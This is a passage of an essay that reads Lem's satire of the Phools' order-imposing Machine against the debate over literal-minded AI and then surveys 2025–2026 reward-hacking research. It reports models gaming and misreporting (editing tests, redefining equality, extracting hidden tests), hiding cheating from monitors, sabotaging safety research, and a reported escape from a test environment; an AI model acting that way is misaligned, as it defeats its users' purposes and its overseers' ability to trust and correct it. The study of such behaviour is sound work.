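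Lem therefore saw some danger in a machine that does exactly what it has been told. The steel mill is a clear example, and he says that no initial instructions could allow for everything from the tails to a general decline in intelligence. But most of the harm in his larger example comes from ignorance, because the Black Box doesn't understand its own methods and the board can't tell when to stop it. The Phools' Machine, however, knows what a disc is and explains it to anyone who asks. Lem also didn't expect machines to turn against people. In the same chapter he dismisses their revolt as a medieval myth in modern dress and says that no such device will become an "Electronic Antichrist".

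*Summa* also contains Lem's closest equivalent to a commentary on the Phools, although he does not mention them there. He writes that a regulator can choose only among the conditions that a society's fixed rules allow. If private ownership cannot be changed, the regulator has fewer options, and force may be the only way to keep the society stable. He compares the result to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps. The Plenum had ruled out every change in ownership before it sent for the inventor. It then banned force as well, so the Machine could change very little except the Phools themselves.

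Lem concludes that machines may help people study a society, but that people should still make the decisions. This advice would not have helped the Phools much, because the Plenum would have made the decisions for them.

Lem's late remarks add little on this point. In a comment on Lem.pl, written forty-six years after *Dialogues*, he recalled the book's arguments about rebuilding a dead person from atoms, copying a mind into a computer and connecting two brains, but did not mention governing machines. The page also praises the book for many predictions that came true, including the collapse of the communist command economy. Philonous had blamed that economy's faults on people and institutions rather than on computers.

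### Satire is not a forecast

Jarzębski doubts that political science fiction discovers much about the future. He agrees with Lem's own complaint that writers in the genre rarely invent a new social situation and mostly add new technology to ones readers already know. If that is true of this story, the Machine is a familiar kind of ruler, and reading the story as a prediction about computers misses what it satirizes.

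The objection is right about predictions. A satirist chooses the outcome that is funniest or most shaming, not the one that is most probable. Lem wasn't predicting that washing machines would join gangs. He made his claims about future technology in books such as *Summa*, where readers can hold him to them. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with seeing, in the 1960s, that machines which evolved their own methods would do better than machines that followed explicit rules. Its evidence comes from *Summa*, not from Tichy's adventures.

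A satire can still contain an inference that holds or fails. Readers can judge whether Swift's conclusion in "A Modest Proposal" follows from his premise, even though nobody carried out the proposal. The inference in the Twenty-fourth Voyage is that people left out of a ruler's goal are safe only while leaving them alone is the tidiest option. This could be true of a ministry as well as a machine. Whether anyone would build such a ruler is a separate question, on which the story offers no evidence.

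Lem seems to have wanted his satires to apply beyond one time and place. In *Lem's Opinion*, he praised one of his novels, a paranoid vision of life in a closed system, because it did not deal with a passing political arrangement and could apply to many cultures and times. He was discussing a different book, and authors often prefer readings that will keep their work in print. Still, a writer with that ambition is unlikely to have wanted the Machine to stand only for Stalin.

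The Machine stands for a regime, but the story is also about machines. An allegory depends on what readers already believe about its symbols. The pigs in George Orwell's *Animal Farm* make convincing tyrants partly because people think of pigs as clever and greedy. Lem's joke works only if it seems natural that a machine told to establish order would take the instruction literally. Hardly anyone in Poland had seen a computer in 1953, so his first readers must have got that expectation from somewhere else, quite possibly from dealing with officials.

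## Whether a capable machine would be literal-minded

A modern reader may find the Machine's literalism hard to believe. It can rebuild bodies, plan a planet and choose music for a queue, so it should be able to work out that nobody wanted to be a disc. A machine stupid enough to make that mistake couldn't reorganize a planet. On this view, the story is a poor warning about capable machines, however good it is as satire.

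### Happy people in jars

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes this objection to several later stories. Its title refers to a magazine article's suggestion that a computer told to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that warns about advanced AI, published a similar example in which a superintelligent machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

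Loosemore finds the description of the machine inconsistent. It is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that kindness to people might mean forcing them into something they violently oppose. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars, and Loosemore sees no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing them. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also understand what people meant by a request. He counts the ability to balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence.

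Loosemore's main argument goes further than common sense. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Any capable machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. If its engineers tell it that a plan conflicts with what they intended, that is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. A machine that carries on regardless is treating its conclusions as infallible.
4. This contradicts what it knows about itself, so no coherent and intelligent machine would do it.

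He even expects a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to take more account of context. In his view, people imagine maverick nannies because they assume that an AI must work by formal logic from explicit statements of its goals. He prefers a design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they settle on what best fits the whole situation. He points out that about seven billion systems of this kind, namely people, had general intelligence in 2014, while no logical machine did.

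Loosemore imagines the engineers confronting the nanny about the drip, and says the story makes sense only if the nanny answers "I don't care." Lem had written such a scene sixty-one years earlier, in which the Plenum orders the Machine to stop and it complains that they are holding up the work.

### Knowing a wish and acting on it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine built to maximize happiness might understand that its programmers would hate the result and pursue it anyway, because its goal is happiness as they defined it rather than their approval.

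In passages that Loosemore quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, says critics imagine a ghost in the machine, a mind that receives its code as a set of instructions, looks it over and declines to carry out the silly parts. No such separate mind exists, because the machine's mind consists of the code. Programmers could add more code to check the machine's plans against their intentions, which Yudkowsky thinks is an extremely good idea. But a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. That is a fair reply to this version of the example, and a rule about asking first could help. But somebody still has to word the rule, and the Phools' voluntary clause was a rule of that kind too.

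The two sides disagree about what a goal is. In Loosemore's second premise, the goal is a belief about what the engineers want, so their protests are evidence that the belief is false. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the goal is the standard by which the machine ranks outcomes, so the machine can learn from the protests what the engineers want without discovering any mistake of its own.

Extra intelligence may not help if a machine ignores what the Phools want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine gives the discs a score of 100 for order and gives feeding the labourers a score of 60. It is 99 per cent sure that the Phools don't want to be discs and 90 per cent sure that they would accept food. If it ranks plans by order alone, it chooses the discs. If it multiplies each score by the chance that the Phools want the plan, the discs get 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the food gets 60 × 0.9 = 54, so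 it chooses the food. If a more intelligent machine were 99.99 per cent sure that nobody wants to be a disc, the discs' score would drop to 0.01 under the second method but stay at 100 under the first.

Loosemore's contradiction therefore doesn't arise for a machine that ranks plans by order alone. It can recognize that it makes mistakes about facts and still be right that discs are more orderly than Phools. His point about engineering still holds, though. Nobody has to build such a machine, and the AI systems that now work best do not much resemble it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are networks of simple elements that have learned from a vast amount of human writing. They are closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the logical one, so they are a fairer test of his optimism than an imaginary nanny is. They are a weaker test of Bostrom's claim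 because they do not pursue one stated goal to its limit.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two. It agrees that even small flaws in a machine's motives are dangerous if the machine pursues long-term results with all its strength, but argues that developers don't need to build such machines. They can aim for AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways, which leaves more room for error. A Machine with a terrible idea of order would have done limited harm if it had stopped when the Plenum told it to.

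### What AI systems do when the task has a gap

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the stated task while defeating its purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a famous case from 2016, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game and drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. The overview was published by MIRI, which is on one side of the dispute, but nobody contests this case. It doesn't help either side much, because the program had no concept of a race and so couldn't knowingly disregard what its designers wanted.

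Something similar can happen with a language model that can correctly interpret what people say. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it had tried to train a "Nerdy" personality, and the program that scored the answers happened to give higher marks to those that mentioned such creatures. The models learned the habit, and later models learned it from their answers. Nothing in this episode suggests that the models were trying to outwit anyone.

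*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks that could not be completed honestly. Each task had a written description and a set of automatic tests, which the researchers had altered to contradict the description. For example, a test might require a program to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated.

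OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks, which involved repairing real software. It passed 54 per cent of a second set, where passing was harder to excuse because the tests also contradicted one another. On short, self-contained puzzles with a single altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that any two things would count as equal. A program that had merely misread a request about prime numbers would be unlikely to do any of this.

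Cheating is now common enough to spoil measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours if such cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

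METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it says the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

Models also game tasks that don't involve programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight test settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model working as a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it by claiming somebody else's sale. In another, a customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance but can withhold the link from rude ones.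 Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time.

### Why better models may game more

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning, and the later model in each pair gamed more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a grading program scores each attempt and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If gaming came from stupidity, it should have faded as the models improved. Part of the rise may reflect skill, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at them. All six models tested with different amounts of time to reason also gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

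Results from other researchers are mixed. Rogero cites one report in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and a second study, SpecBench, that found the opposite. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, more capable models usually cheated more, but newer models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one. Greater ability makes cheating both easier and less necessary, so there is no reason to expect a single trend.

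Training is a more likely cause. A grader can reward only what it detects, so a model that exploits a flaw in the grading gets the same reward as one that does the work. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple simulated worlds that had both a visible score and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible score raised that score but did not improve the hidden one, and could make it worse. This is roughly what one would expect from the formal result about omitted goods.

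### Whether the models know what people meant

A low honesty score doesn't show what a model understood. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. It tested seven AI agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files by themselves, on datasets with a planted shortcut. In one task, the samples come in groups, such as readings from the same device, and each group has its own fixed quirk. An agent can look up a group's average result instead of learning how the measurements predict the result. This improves its score on a public test that uses groups it has already seen, but doesn't help on a hidden test with new ones.

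Two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also served as judges, and on average they classed 57.1 per cent of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. A judge from outside the seven classed 59.5 per cent that way. Looking up a group's average is often sensible, as when a shop predicts its regular customers' spending from what they spent last year, so an agent that had not been warned against these specific shortcuts could have an excuse. Half the runs did include such a warning, and the rate in those runs was still 54 per cent.

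In the clear cases of gaming, six of the seven agents nearly always showed that they were aware of the shortcut. An agent can know about a shortcut without realising that nobody wants it, and the agents differed on this. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 per cent of its cases and questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1 per cent. It may have missed the point of the exercise, or understood it without saying so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 per cent of its cases and submitted the solution anyway, which is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

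But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed a model's beliefs and observed its behaviour. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that included no safety training. One copy learned from invented documents that OpenAI's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

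The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, even though it had learned that the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

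This is close to a direct test of the disagreement between Loosemore and his opponents. The late version had information about what its makers wanted, but mostly did what it expected to score well. It was not the o3 that the public used, which had safety training, and the size of the effect varied between tasks. The result also differs from Bostrom's example, in which the machine is devoted to a goal that somebody wrote down. This model behaved more as if it were trying to work out what would be rewarded.

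Humans also behave this way, which is a problem for Loosemore because the seven billion people he cites as examples of a sound design include embezzlers. Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial instinct*, sees Lem's robots as flawed in the same ways as people, and argues that anyone who tries to build human-like minds should expect them to have those flaws. She thinks fears of superintelligence are unfounded and takes Lem's lesson to be about human and social failures. But a machine that understands its employer and cuts corners anyway would fit her reading of Lem well.

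In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare language models with people, who often cheat when a task is going badly. Using everyday stories that contained no cheating, they identified a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger in three language models as failures pile up. On impossible or difficult programming tasks, it rose in the turns before a model cheated. When they weakened the pattern moderately in the model Qwen, it cheated less. Weakening it further made Qwen misunderstand its results, and it began to read failed tests as passes. The pattern does not explain all cheating, because in another model, GPT-OSS, it was no stronger before cheating than before an honest failure.

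### How much instructions and training help

Language models usually infer unstated wishes well. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter gets a shorter letter, not a blank page. Even in experiments designed to tempt them to cheat, models often behave as people would want. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play 21 text games, each with a planted chance to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution. On average, the models took the chance in 17.2 per cent of three-game sessions. Merely opening the hidden file counted as cheating, so some of those models may only have been looking around. In an early trial, Prasad and colleagues asked five agents to improve the training of a small language model and found no clear cheating, even after pressuring the agents and setting them unattainable targets.

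Researchers can also reduce gaming by telling models what they want, though the size of the effect varies a lot. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model cheated.

| Remedy | Model and task | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions | GPT-5, short puzzles | 92 | 1 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, software repairs | 66 | 54 | Zhong and colleagues |
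| Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, software repairs | 54 | 9 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call a person | o3, software repairs | 49 | 12 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Warning against shortcuts | GPT-5.4, data tasks | 62.2 | 37.8 | Prasad and colleagues |
| Warning against shortcuts | DeepSeek V4 Pro, data tasks | 51.1 | 59.4 | Prasad and colleagues |
| Request to judge each experiment's validity | Agents that logged their work, data tasks | 55.6 | 56.3 | Prasad and colleagues |

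The strictest instructions told GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On short puzzles, this almost ended the cheating, so perhaps GPT-5 had misjudged what the user would prefer, or needed permission to fail. On software repairs, similar instructions made little difference until the researchers gave the model a way to hand the task back to a person. That option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models they tested but did not eliminate it.

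These remedies work best when somebody has foreseen the exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit they wanted each model to avoid, and they point out that people using AI systems in real work would seldom know which one to name. The Plenum, for example, thought to rule out force, but it would have needed remarkable foresight to rule out turning citizens into discs.

Training against gaming also helps, but it can miss some of the behaviour. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on its training tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex work. The developers had more success with a stranger method, which was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was allowed, so it could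 cheat without learning to disobey. Other researchers have since found gaps in this method.

Developers can also penalize a model when its written reasoning mentions cheating, but models trained this way may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. A fall in detected cheating can therefore be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and says it could become more worried if later models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

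Most of these experiments took place in closed test environments, where cheating does little harm. But in July 2026, Rogero reports, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Nobody had asked for a cyberattack, and it would be odd if systems capable of one had no idea of that.

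### What the Machine understands

AI systems show both kinds of failure. The boat's program didn't understand the race, and nothing suggests that the models that favoured goblins knew what their trainers wanted. In the other cases, a model's instructions or its own written reasoning identified the intended task, and the model still took the shortcut. "Indifference" is slightly too strong a word even for these cases, because clearer instructions often changed the models' behaviour. The models seem to give some weight to what people intended, but the prospect of a better score can outweigh it.

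The Phools' Machine, which knew enough to hide the discs from the crowd, shows indifference in a purer form. When the Plenum explains its objections in person, which is the strictest instruction anyone on the planet can give, the Machine does not change its plans. The only thing it seems unable to understand is why anybody would prefer being a Phool, and it might not have cared even if somebody had explained that. So Loosemore's objection shows that a machine need not be built this way, not that the Machine is impossible.

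The Machine also differs from the models in its goal. A model that changes the meaning of "equals" only makes a program appear correct. The Machine has no grader to impress, takes criticism badly, and produces real order at great trouble and expense. If it had gamed its task as the models do, it might have sent the Plenum a report certifying that order was now absolute. The labourers would still have been hungry, but no one would have lost their arms and legs.
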